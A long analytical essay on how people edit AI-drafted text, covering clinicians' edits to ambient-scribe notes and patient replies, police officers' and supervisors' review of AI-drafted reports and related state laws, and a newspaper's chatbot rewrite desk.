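The problem can arise even when a person writes the whole text and asks software only to tidy it. In one of Abdulhai's examples, a student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so perhaps America was not ready for them. A model told to correct the grammar reversed the claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and dropped the "perhaps". A writer who expected only grammar corrections could easily miss these changes.

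The reply also fails for texts that people read as evidence about the writer. Recipients read an apology as a sign that the sender has thought about what happened, and employers read a job application to see how the applicant thinks and writes. Röttger's writers seemed much better educated and richer when they used AI, so readers learned less about them. Baumler's participants found their edited apologies authentic, but nobody asked the intended recipients. Wording is much of what readers want from a literary translation, so a version with no mistranslated sentences can still be poor.

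Finally, surviving wording matters where an institution collects many texts to hear independent views, as in a public consultation or peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. A detection company had classed 21% of them as AI-generated. Those reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance, and their scores averaged a point higher. Lenient reviewers may be more inclined to use AI, so the models didn't necessarily cause the difference. Still, an organiser who receives three favourable reviews will treat them as three separate judgements. If all three reviewers lightly edited drafts from the same model, the reviews may contain much less independent judgement than that, even if each reviewer agrees with every sentence they signed.

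## What do clinicians change in AI-drafted notes and messages?

Some hospitals keep the software's draft of a visit note alongside the version the clinician signed, which lets researchers study editing at work as well as in experiments, where they choose the drafts. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of these pairs and found that doctors changed doses, diagnoses and test orders, which is good evidence of control. Errors that doctors overlooked are much harder to find because they are the same in both versions.

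### From the conversation to the signed note

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The clinician starts a recording, often on a phone, and talks to the patient as usual. Speech recognition transcribes the recording, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft, typically with sections for the patient's history, physical examination, test results, and the clinician's assessment and plan. The clinician picks the sections she wants, edits them in the patient's record, and signs the note.

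*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, contrasts ambient scribes with dictation, in which the clinician speaks the note and the software only has to get the words right. An ambient scribe also has to select what belongs in the note, work out who said it and state it with the right degree of certainty, so its drafts can go wrong in more ways.

The clinician was in the room, which puts her in a better position than a doctor who signs a discharge letter for a patient she never met. But her memory fades. In Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 American emergency departments, clinicians completed AI-assisted notes an average of 21 hours after deciding where the patient should go next. (A few very late notes may account for much of that average.)

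If the product provides a transcript, it is more reliable than a day-old memory. But *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that none of six products consistently produced an error-free transcript, and that repeated or missing words could make some transcripts harder to consult quickly.

The recording and transcript of a visit leave out anything that nobody said aloud. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, many of whom had changed how they talk for this reason. When a patient points at a rash, one clinician says aloud that it is on the right arm. Another narrates each step of an examination. These clinicians influence the draft before the AI writes it, though Guo and colleagues warn that more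 medical jargon in the conversation could confuse patients.

### What is wrong in the drafts

In Taylor's Californian pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 64 drafts, invented statements in 41, and something from the visit misreported or misattributed in 33. They had no concerns about roughly two thirds of the drafts.

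The physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) contained an error that they rated 4 or 5, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the doctor had not proposed it. Omissions were the most common type of error, but the physicians rated a larger share of the inventions 4 or 5 (9 of 41, compared with 7 of 64 omissions).

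In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial products. A language model searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and proposed 13,678. Two models from different developers then tried to refute the 5,898 that seemed important enough to check, and a third model settled disagreements. This panel confirmed 618 errors in 177 of the notes (31.3%). A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors in a blind check, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also thought every rejected error they saw was genuine, so the panel probably rejected many real errors.

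Some of the confirmed errors are serious. Two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. One note listed half the actual dose of paracetamol. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, the software recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment for a heart attack. Other errors might be rarer in a hospital, because the products had no patient record to take a name, sex or date from. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

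The error count also depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had the harsher of the two models reassess the same proposed errors in a fifth of the notes, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% under the panel's standard to 96.5%. Neither figure is the true rate, but the broader standard, under which nearly every draft needs an edit, is arguably closer to an editor's task. Taylor's physicians evidently either set a higher bar for calling something an error or noticed fewer errors.

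Fox and colleagues measured how often drafts are wrong. No clinician edited or signed the 565 drafts, so these percentages don't describe signed notes, and we can't tell from them how many errors clinicians would have corrected. Estimating how many wrong notes reach patients' records also requires knowing how often clinicians detect the errors.

They also don't show whether clinicians would have written better notes unaided, and the evidence on that conflicts. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments. The AI's notes scored higher than the clinicians' for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the AI's notes were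 worse than the clinicians', especially for thoroughness. That evaluation used standardised cases, and clinicians may write fuller notes for a test than between appointments.

### Edits to facts, certainty and style

The vendor's editing figures for Taylor's pilot cover only 960 of the 7,545 notes. The median share of words changed was 9%. Physicians varied widely in how much they edited, and specialty may explain part of the difference. The median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in ear, nose and throat medicine, though the second figure comes from only 21 notes.

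The physicians edited about 85% of notes but reported a concern in only about a third of the drafts they rated for quality. The two figures come from different sets of notes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the editing was not correcting errors.

A larger comparison supports this. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 AI-drafted note sections with the versions finalized by 241 Irvine clinicians. The clinicians mostly cut text, and the final versions contained 28% fewer everyday health terms and 29% fewer clinical terms than the drafts. Clinicians replaced only about 1.2% of the everyday terms they deleted with a direct medical equivalent, such as "hypertension" for "high blood pressure".

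Cho and colleagues also sorted 207 of the clinicians by how they edited. Most made moderate changes, 28 rewrote drafts heavily, and four left the number of terms unchanged in every section. Some of those four may have had only about eleven sections, so they could be careful readers whose drafts happened to be good. Term counts can't distinguish them from clinicians who sign without reading.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight coders classify 713 edits by subject, in 200 notes by 73 Irvine clinicians. An edit could fall into several categories.

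| What the edit changed | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Tone or degree of certainty | 7.2% |

One clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with "500 mg". Others corrected a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or changed which joint had a problem. One draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin, which the clinician changed to a suspected drug reaction after a negative test.

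These edits are the best evidence that clinicians control their notes. To change "one pump" to "500 mg", a clinician had to notice that the dose made no sense and know the right one. The signed note now depends on what the patient actually takes, so she has passed the test for tracking for this type of error. Edits that add detail also show control, because the clinician often supplies information the software never had.

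But the content analysis can show at most how many errors clinicians caught, not what share of all errors they caught. Guo and colleagues selected only notes that clinicians had edited. They had no recordings, so they couldn't verify that an edit was correct or see which errors the clinician had left in place.

Few of the edits in the table changed how certain the text sounded, but those that did go against editors' tendency to leave a machine's emphasis alone. Clinicians changed "due to" to "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that where clinicians replaced text, they added hedges more often than they removed them. Röttger's participants let a model make them sound more confident than they had intended. Doctors may resist this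 better because their training and fear of lawsuits make them alert to overconfidence. One interviewed clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" in case the patient turned out to have it.

The interviews also show that clinicians edit for several reasons besides accuracy. Seventeen of the 30 clinicians talked about protecting the record from errors. They had seen a scribe assign a spouse's transplant to the patient, and include a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy because a nurse came in with a question. But 25 talked about billing, coding or legal requirements, 25 about the detail their specialty needs, and 26 about professional style or brevity.

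These motives overlap. A neurosurgeon makes sure the note states how many weeks of physiotherapy a patient has had, because the insurer may otherwise refuse to approve an operation, and the next doctor may need the same fact. An editor needs a reason to keep caring after a long run of good drafts, and billing rules may provide one. But these rules direct attention to what insurers ask about, which may leave less for a remark that matters only to the patient. The interviewed clinicians were mostly frequent users who volunteered, so they may edit more conscientiously than their colleagues.

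### Why omissions are harder to repair

Suppose a patient mentions in passing that she has lost weight, and the draft leaves it out. One of Taylor's physicians reported a similar omission and rated its potential harm 4 out of 5. A clinician who checks whether each sentence in the draft is true could find every false statement and still miss the weight loss, because the draft doesn't mention it.

To find an omission, a doctor has to go through the conversation, judge whether each thing the patient said belongs in the note, and then search the whole note for it. This takes longer than checking for false statements, and two competent doctors may disagree about what is missing. False statements usually require less judgement because the doctor can check a detail, such as a dose of 500 mg, against the transcript.

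Software with the full transcript also has difficulty identifying omissions. Fox's panel confirmed 32% of the proposed dose and measurement errors and 25% of the proposed inventions, but only 6% of the proposed omissions. The more lenient of the panel's two main models then re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions. It attributed about two thirds of the rejections to judgements about what was important or required, and in a quarter of cases it found the supposedly missing fact elsewhere in the note.

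Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of having a language model check notes. They paired each flawed note with a clean copy and measured how reliably the checker rated the flawed one lower, where 0.5 is chance. The scores were 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered text, and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. Rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the version that did this in separate steps still caught only about a quarter of the notes with an omission.

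Clinicians have an advantage over AI scribes because they know which questions they asked and why. Several of those interviewed add "pertinent negatives", which are symptoms or conditions that the patient denied and that help rule out a disease. Scribes often omit these, so a clinician can learn to check for them. She can't prepare in the same way for the omission of a stray remark about weight loss. She will notice that it's missing only if she heard it, understood that it mattered and remembered it when she opened the draft.

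### Has anyone compared signed notes with recordings?

No published study appears to have checked signed AI-drafted notes against recordings of the visits for remaining errors. Zhou and colleagues did this for notes that physicians dictated in 2016, so they could count the errors left at each stage. Studies of ambient scribes have each had only part of the evidence. Guo and colleagues had drafts and final notes but no recordings. Fox and colleagues had transcripts and drafts but no signed notes. In Taylor's study, physicians assessed their own drafts from memory. Jeong and colleagues traced clinicians' changes back to what the software had received, but this method misses errors that clinicians left unchanged.

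The detection rate for ambient notes in real clinics is therefore unknown. The closest evidence is the simulation in which physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty replies to patients. But those physicians were answering fictitious patients, whereas a clinician who edits a visit note has just spoken to the patient, so she should be better at catching statements that contradict what she remembers. Her advantage is probably smaller for details she never noticed.

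### How far are drafted replies from what a doctor would write?

The largest dataset on messages to patients comes from Dartmouth, where Seegmiller and colleagues collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a rural American health system. No clinician edited a draft in the study, although Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* presents it as a study of how much physicians edit. The researchers trained models on 144,000 of the exchanges and tested them on three sets of messages, 700 in all, by comparing the models' drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves.

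They estimated the editing as follows. A program splits the clinician's reply into sentences and searches the draft for matching content. A match (M) is something the clinician could keep. A sentence with no match is an expected addition (A), and whatever remains in the draft is an expected deletion (D). The score is

2M / (2M + A + D),

which is 1 if the draft contains exactly what the clinician wrote and 0 if they have nothing in common. For example, if the clinician wrote four sentences, the draft has eight, and two match, there are two additions and six deletions. The score is 4/12, or 33%, which Seegmiller and colleagues would interpret as a 33% reduction in editing.

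The best models scored 25% to 26%, close to the 24% average when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Most of the expected editing may therefore reflect the many acceptable ways to answer a message, and a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong.

The method also assumes that editors would keep working until the draft matched what they would have written alone. Anchoring makes this unlikely. The Indian ophthalmologists left most of their drafts unchanged, though they surely wouldn't have written the same answers themselves. The Dartmouth score is better understood as measuring how much an editor would have to change to remove the draft's influence, which is probably much more than real editors change.

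The comparison is more informative about what drafts contain. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, and clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Additional training on the types of content that clinicians include raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

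### Discarding a draft as a form of control

When a draft gives advice about diet but the physician needs to ask about pregnancy, a small correction isn't enough. The physician has to discard the draft's approach, and probably the whole draft. Clinicians often discard drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians and their staff used 12% of the drafts in one live trial and an average of 20% in another. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined, and only 2.6% of drafts were sent with minimal or no editing. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a similar figure of 19.4%. The Dutch doctors were unusually willing to start from the draft, since they chose a blank reply only 42% of the time.

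Clinicians may discard drafts simply because editing them is too much work. Burdick, a physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts help substantially only if the physician has to edit less than 30% of the content. But discarding is still the strongest form of control an editor has. It corrects errors of every type at once, including omissions and misplaced emphasis, because the clinician then answers the message as she would have without the software. The automated check found more errors in discarded drafts than in used ones, which suggests that clinicians are somewhat selective about which drafts they discard.

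However, an unused draft wasn't necessarily rejected. The clinician may have ignored it, telephoned the patient or begun typing out of habit. A doctor who never opens the drafts controls her replies completely, but her record doesn't show whether she would catch a mistake in a draft she did use. Clinicians may also discard drafts for reasons unrelated to safety. In one of the trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, the barriers to using drafts included tone and relevance as well as accuracy. If clinicians discard mainly the long and awkward drafts, the fifth they keep may include a short, friendly draft with a dangerous omission.

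For the same reason, a hospital can't tell from rising use of AI drafts whether its clinicians are losing control. Clinicians may be using more drafts because the drafts have improved, or because they have become less choosy. The hospital would need to know whether they still discard bad drafts.

With visit notes, clinicians can also discard part of a draft. Some of the Irvine clinicians use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. One psychiatry clinician found the drafted assessments and plans "severely lacking", because so much of the work is inferring what patients mean from what they say. A clinician with that complaint can keep the drafted history and write the assessment, which contains most of her own judgement, from scratch.

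## What happens when police officers edit AI-drafted reports?

Like a clinician who edits an ambient scribe's note, a police officer who edits an AI-drafted report took part in the encounter it describes. But a patient and her doctor both want the note to be right, whereas a police report can help to jail the person it describes, who has no part in writing it. There is also less evidence on how officers edit than on how clinicians do, because the best-known police product did not originally keep its drafts.

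### From the body camera to the signed report

Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, launched Draft One, which drafts police reports, in April 2024. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The software transcribes the audio from the officer's body camera. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest, and a language model (GPT-4 in the version studied) writes a narrative from the transcript and these details. An Oklahoma City sergeant told Fortune (2024) that his draft took eight seconds. He would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report.

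The AI draft contains bracketed placeholders for missing information. Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* opens with a sample about a driver stopped for speeding near a school, which reads smoothly up to "[INSERT method of speed determination]". Other brackets mark where the officer's reason for giving a warning instead of a ticket belongs, and anything that happened after the recording ended.

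The officer fills in the gaps in the draft, corrects the rest and signs an acknowledgement. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that officers in Gilbert, Arizona, confirm that they have reviewed the report in detail and believe it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". A supervisor then approves the report.

Axon offers several safeguards against officers signing drafts they haven't read. Departments can make officers fill in the brackets or contribute a minimum amount of their own text, and the software can insert deliberate errors for them to remove. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that officers can quickly delete the brackets. Axon had also told a Colorado department about a bug that let officers bypass the safeguards at least three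 times.

### What the microphone misses

Draft One works from speech alone, so it leaves out anything unspoken, including much of what makes a stop or an arrest lawful. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes a drunk-driving arrest in Arizona in October 2026. The trooper, who used a different product, Truleo, reported a speed over 100 mph, a smell of alcohol, bloodshot eyes and a failed eye-movement test. A microphone picks up none of these unless somebody mentions them, and it can't record what an officer feared or whether a suspect reached for something.

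Officers can compensate by narrating, as some clinicians do. The department that Adams and colleagues studied trained its officers to describe what they saw and did while the camera was running. But an officer who narrates also interprets. If he calls out that a suspect is reaching for his waistband, the draft may well include that claim, whether or not it is true, and a reader could assume that the recording confirms it.

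Brackets improve on an ordinary clinic draft by making some omissions visible. But the software can leave a bracket only where a fact would normally appear, such as how the officer measured a car's speed. Nothing would prompt it to leave one for a neighbour who watched silently from a window. Reviewers may also leave a visible gap unfilled, as physicians did when they signed dictated notes that still contained question marks.

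Some errors occur because the software misunderstands speech. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) reports that a draft in Heber City, Utah, stated that the officer had turned into a frog, after the software picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Few officers would sign a report containing that claim, but *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a more plausible error from Australia. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, whereas on the footage she said there had been no threats. An officer caught the error while testing Draft One on a past case.

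People often say "yeah" to show that they are listening, and EFF suggests that a model could mistake this for agreement, or even for a confession. The officer who was there is best able to tell the difference.

Reports will still need checking if AI drafts them from video as well as sound. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) tested models that analyse both in police recordings. Depending on the model, the footage did not support 13.6% to 29.5% of the events reported, and the models attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances to the wrong person. Misattribution is serious in a police report because a threat or an admission counts against the person named as the speaker.

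### Can officers check a draft against their memory?

Officers can add what the microphone missed from memory, but memory is a weaker standard for checking a draft than a recording because reading the draft can change it. The Oklahoma City sergeant praised his draft for including the colour of the suspects' car, which he didn't remember another officer mentioning. The detail may well have been right, and he could have played the recording to confirm it. But he couldn't honestly describe it as his own recollection, as officers in Gilbert are asked to do in their acknowledgement.

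*Reducing the Impact of AI-Generated Misinformation on Memory and Perception* describes an experiment in which 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated report. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, found that errors in such a report can distort people's memory of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report partly protected against this. The effect may be smaller in practice, because an officer who attended an incident should have a stronger memory of it than someone who read a summary. But if an officer reads the draft before consulting his memory, the draft may already have altered the memory he checks it against.

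Carnegie Mellon University tested editing more directly by having experienced officers correct reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. They had no training in editing AI text, and their edits had no real consequences. The reports were also prewritten, so the results are weak evidence of how well officers check drafts about incidents they attended.

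### Eighty-five officers and no time saved

Axon's launch publicity for Draft One quoted an officer whose agency had cut the time spent on reports by 82%. To test whether the tool saves time, Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it and 43 to write as usual. They timed 755 reports from when an officer opened a new report to when the officer submitted it for approval.

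The difference in time was too small to distinguish from chance. In an analysis that limited the influence of a few extremely long reports, the Draft One group's reports took about 2% less time, with a margin of error of roughly 20% either way. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest saving, but it rules out anything close to 82% of the total time. Among reports that took less than an hour, those from the Draft One group took slightly longer. A comparison covering a full year and 6,084 reports also found no significant saving.

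Adams and colleagues suggest two explanations. Officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work consists of entering data about people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. A third possibility is that officers used the time they saved on writing to check the draft, which would help preserve meaningful control. The trial measured only duration, so its results can't distinguish an officer who reviewed the draft carefully from one who signed it at once and then spent half an hour on the forms.

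Many of the officers thought they had saved time anyway. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) studied their perceptions after the trial, and Adams said in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* that about half believed this. This makes it hard to rely on the favourable figures in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), a paper by the developers of another tool. Officers rated that tool's drafts 4.46 out of 5 and estimated that it saved them 22 minutes per report, but nobody appears to have timed them.

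### Does a supervisor's review catch what the officer missed?

In most departments, a sergeant must also approve a report before it becomes official. In 2026, Adams and his co-authors tested this second review by recruiting 92 reviewers with the rank of sergeant or above and an average of 21.8 years' experience of approving reports. The reviewers made 354 assessments of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which officers had used AI. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, 20 of the 80 reports began as Draft One drafts.

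| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall quality rating | No reliable difference |
| Accuracy rating | Lower for AI-assisted reports (p = 0.038) |
| Share approved | About 22% for both kinds |
| Guessing which reports used AI | No better than a coin flip |

Adams estimates that AI assistance moved a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy. The drop is noticeable, but the evidence for it is modest. Reviewers rated reports on six dimensions, and if those ratings were independent, chance alone would produce at least one unadjusted p-value as low as the one for accuracy about one time in five. All six estimates were negative, which would be stronger evidence under the same assumption (p = 0.031). But ratings of the same report are rarely independent, because a reviewer who dislikes it is likely to mark it down on several dimensions.

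These supervisors would have sent back nearly four reports in five, which matches earlier estimates from the field. Yet they approved AI-assisted reports as often as the others, although they rated them lower for accuracy and completeness. Adams and his co-authors conclude that supervisors' standards lead them to give too little weight to the complexity of AI prose and to miss the information that an audio-only draft leaves out. Another possible explanation is that the study was too small to detect a difference in approval. If each report received about the same number of assessments, only about 89 were of AI-assisted reports, too few to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

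The reviewers had not attended the incidents, so their accuracy ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to them. They could rate a report highly despite a false sentence about a knife if it fitted the rest of the narrative, or mark down a true account because the officer told it in a confusing order. The ACLU takes the result as a sign that experienced managers recognise that AI reports are less accurate. That may be right, but only comparing the reports with the recordings could establish whether the AI-assisted ones contained more false statements.

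A sergeant reviewing the report faces the same difficulty. If an officer misses half the errors in a draft and the sergeant misses half of those that remain, a quarter get through. That estimate is reasonable for errors visible in the text, such as a missing address or two times that contradict each other. But for a plausible falsehood, such as the threat in the Australian draft, a sergeant who doesn't open the recording will miss nearly everything the officer missed, so about half of those errors survive.

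Supervisors also can't single out AI-assisted reports for closer review unless someone tells them which ones they are. An article on Police1, a news site for officers, advises supervisors to look for sudden changes in an officer's style. This might work better than the experiment suggests, because the reviewers in the experiment had no earlier reports by the same officers to compare. The article also advises having the officer explain the incident in their own words, which seems more useful because it brings in information that isn't in the report.

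### Axon's own comparison

Axon's study had a similar design and reached a more favourable conclusion. Axon gave 118 reports to 24 outside experts in policing, criminal law and equity, and each report received two ratings. Half the reports had started as Draft One drafts that officers then edited and submitted. The experts didn't know which reports these were. On a scale of 1 to 5, the AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The AI-assisted reports also used fewer vigorous words to describe suspects' actions, which Axon thinks may better support the presumption of innocence.

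Axon credits the result partly to calibration that keeps the drafts "factual and reliable", but accuracy was not among the five dimensions the study rated. The study also didn't randomly assign officers to use Draft One. Axon took the reports from customers who share data with it, so the officers who used the product may already have been better or worse writers than those who didn't.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither found a clear difference in completeness, and both are consistent with AI drafts improving grammar and organisation but not factual content. They conflict on readability. The text analysis by Adams and his co-authors found that AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read, while Axon's experts found the terminology more suitable for the public. If I had to base a purchasing decision on one of them, I would choose the study that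 used reports from a randomised trial and included questions about accuracy, though it was small and tested an early version of the product.

### The drafts that Axon did not keep

Researchers could learn more about officers' editing by comparing drafts with signed reports, as they have done with clinic notes, but EFF found this was impossible when it requested records from police departments in 2025. Officers copied the finished text into their department's records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what the officer had changed. Some departments couldn't list the reports that had used Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because its reports carried a searchable disclosure.

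An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that the company didn't store the original draft "by design", because it didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Axon gave a different reason in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), saying that police have long kept only the final, approved report and that Draft One follows the same practice. Axon added that an unalterable log records each use, and that departments could now export counts of the drafts each officer had generated and submitted.

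Axon is right about the tradition, but the comparison is weak because when an officer revises his own sentences, both versions come from the same witness. With Draft One, software writes the first version and the witness edits it, so his changes are the most direct evidence of what he contributed. Usage figures can't replace that evidence, because they could be identical for an officer who corrects every draft and one who corrects none.

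EFF opposes any police use of these tools, and its claim that Axon seems to have designed Draft One to avoid audits is partly about motive. Its factual findings come from Axon's manuals, Axon's emails and an Axon employee's remarks, so they don't depend on EFF's views. But EFF may expect too much from keeping the AI draft, because a final report that matches the draft doesn't show whether the officer checked it.

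Axon has since shown that it can compare drafts with submitted reports. Its *FAQ* (2025) describes a voluntary programme, dated June 2025, in which a language model makes this comparison and summarises the officers' changes. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes another programme, which learns a department's preferred style from the same pairs of drafts and reports so that officers have less to edit. Both programmes aim to improve the product, and neither gives sergeants a list of officers who never change their drafts.

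### What California and Utah require

California now requires departments to keep the draft. Under State of California's *California SB 524*, in force since January 2026, a department must:

- identify the AI program in the report and state that AI wrote all or part of it;
- have the officer sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report;
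- keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it used.

The signature covers the facts themselves, whereas Axon's acknowledgement covers only the officer's recollection. The law also requires evidence for each text, unlike the EU's code for publishers. A lawyer who obtains the retained draft can now see if an officer deleted an inconvenient remark, which is not a case of automation bias because the officer has full control over the report.

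The law still leaves gaps. It doesn't require officers to replay the recording, or anyone to compare the draft with the report. It requires only the first draft to be kept, even if the officer generates several. A draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, which presumably makes it harder for a defence lawyer to argue that an edited sentence shows the officer changed their story. The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts from camera recordings or dictation, so it may not apply when an officer types notes into a general chatbot.

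The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* reports that Utah and California both require disclosure and have added safeguards for accuracy and oversight. Belanger describes Utah's initiative as similar to California's but less robust. The main difference for editing is that Utah, unlike California, does not require police to keep the AI draft. Without that draft, a reader knows that software contributed to a report but not what it contributed.

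Police departments have responded to California's law in different ways. Fresno police said in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) that Draft One already produced the disclosure, acknowledgement and audit trail, and that they were working with the vendor to preserve drafts. San Diego's department ordered officers in December 2025 not to use AI for reports. By July 2026 it was asking vendors about AI report-writing products and specifying that officers must keep control over the content and structure of their reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles has signed a $235 million deal with Axon that includes a drafting tool, and its chief information officer said the safeguard was the required officer review.

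In the Arizona drunk-driving case, the court knew that AI had helped with the report but couldn't see how. The report ended with a notice that Truleo had assisted and that all the facts came from the trooper's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel, who handled the initial hearing, released the driver because he couldn't tell which allegations the AI had written, and the trooper's original account wasn't included. The case could still go ahead. Pereira and Watts, in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, quote a representative of the trooper's department as saying that its policy requires troopers to check drafts against body-camera footage and other evidence, but Fenzel couldn't tell from the policy whether this trooper had followed it.

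Even California's rules might not have satisfied him, because they don't expressly require departments to keep an officer's original notes. Local prosecutors have since offered police a sample disclosure in which the officer states that AI helped only with things like grammar and organisation and that the officer provided all the facts. That could be true of a report that began as an officer's own notes, but it would be false for a typical Draft One report, which takes many of its facts from the recording.

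### Reports that nobody tests

Most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, so the defence seldom gets the chance at trial to compare the report with the recording and question the officer about any difference. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) points out that the police report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors use it to choose charges, judges use it to decide on detention, and it influences plea bargains and sentences. Ferguson expects AI drafts to matter most in misdemeanours and minor felonies, where there is little further investigation.

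Police reports contained errors and bias long before AI. A draft based on a recording may include facts that an officer would have forgotten or preferred to leave out, which would help some defendants. Other defendants depend heavily on the officer's edit, because the police hold the footage and the defence sees it only if someone discloses it.

Suppose a suspect says "yeah" to show that he is listening, and the draft records this as an admission. The officer skims the draft and signs it, and the sergeant approves a report that reads well. The prosecutor sees an admission and offers a short sentence in exchange for a guilty plea. The suspect's lawyer could request the recording and hear what he said, but she has dozens of other cases, and he may not remember saying "yeah". If he accepts the offer, the officer will probably never have to explain where the admission came from.

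## What has human editing achieved in newsrooms and government offices?

Newspapers had editors long before software could draft an article. A news editor usually wasn't at the event, so the job has always involved asking reporters how they know something. A published article has many readers, and some of them know the subject and will complain about a mistake. Few people outside the justice system read a police report. Newsrooms should therefore be better than police departments at catching a draft's errors, and more likely to hear about the ones they miss.

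### A rewrite desk in Cleveland

Newspapers once had rewrite desks, where journalists took calls from reporters in the field and turned their notes into prose. The *Plain Dealer*, Cleveland's largest newspaper, revived the idea in January 2026 with a chatbot doing the writing. Oremus and Nover (2026) describe the process in *A newspaper has a new star writer. It isn't human*. A reporter types up notes and quotations and sends them to the desk's editor, who has the chatbot turn them into an article. The editor reviews the draft, then the reporter gives it a final review before publication. Most of these articles are short, simple stories from three suburban counties, and some only rewrite a press release.

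Both reviewers have the reporter's notes, so either can check the draft against them. The reporter also knows things that aren't in the notes. Hannah Drown, who covers one of the counties, told Oremus and Nover that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is and what tone to take. If reporters do this for every story, they control its emphasis before the chatbot writes anything.

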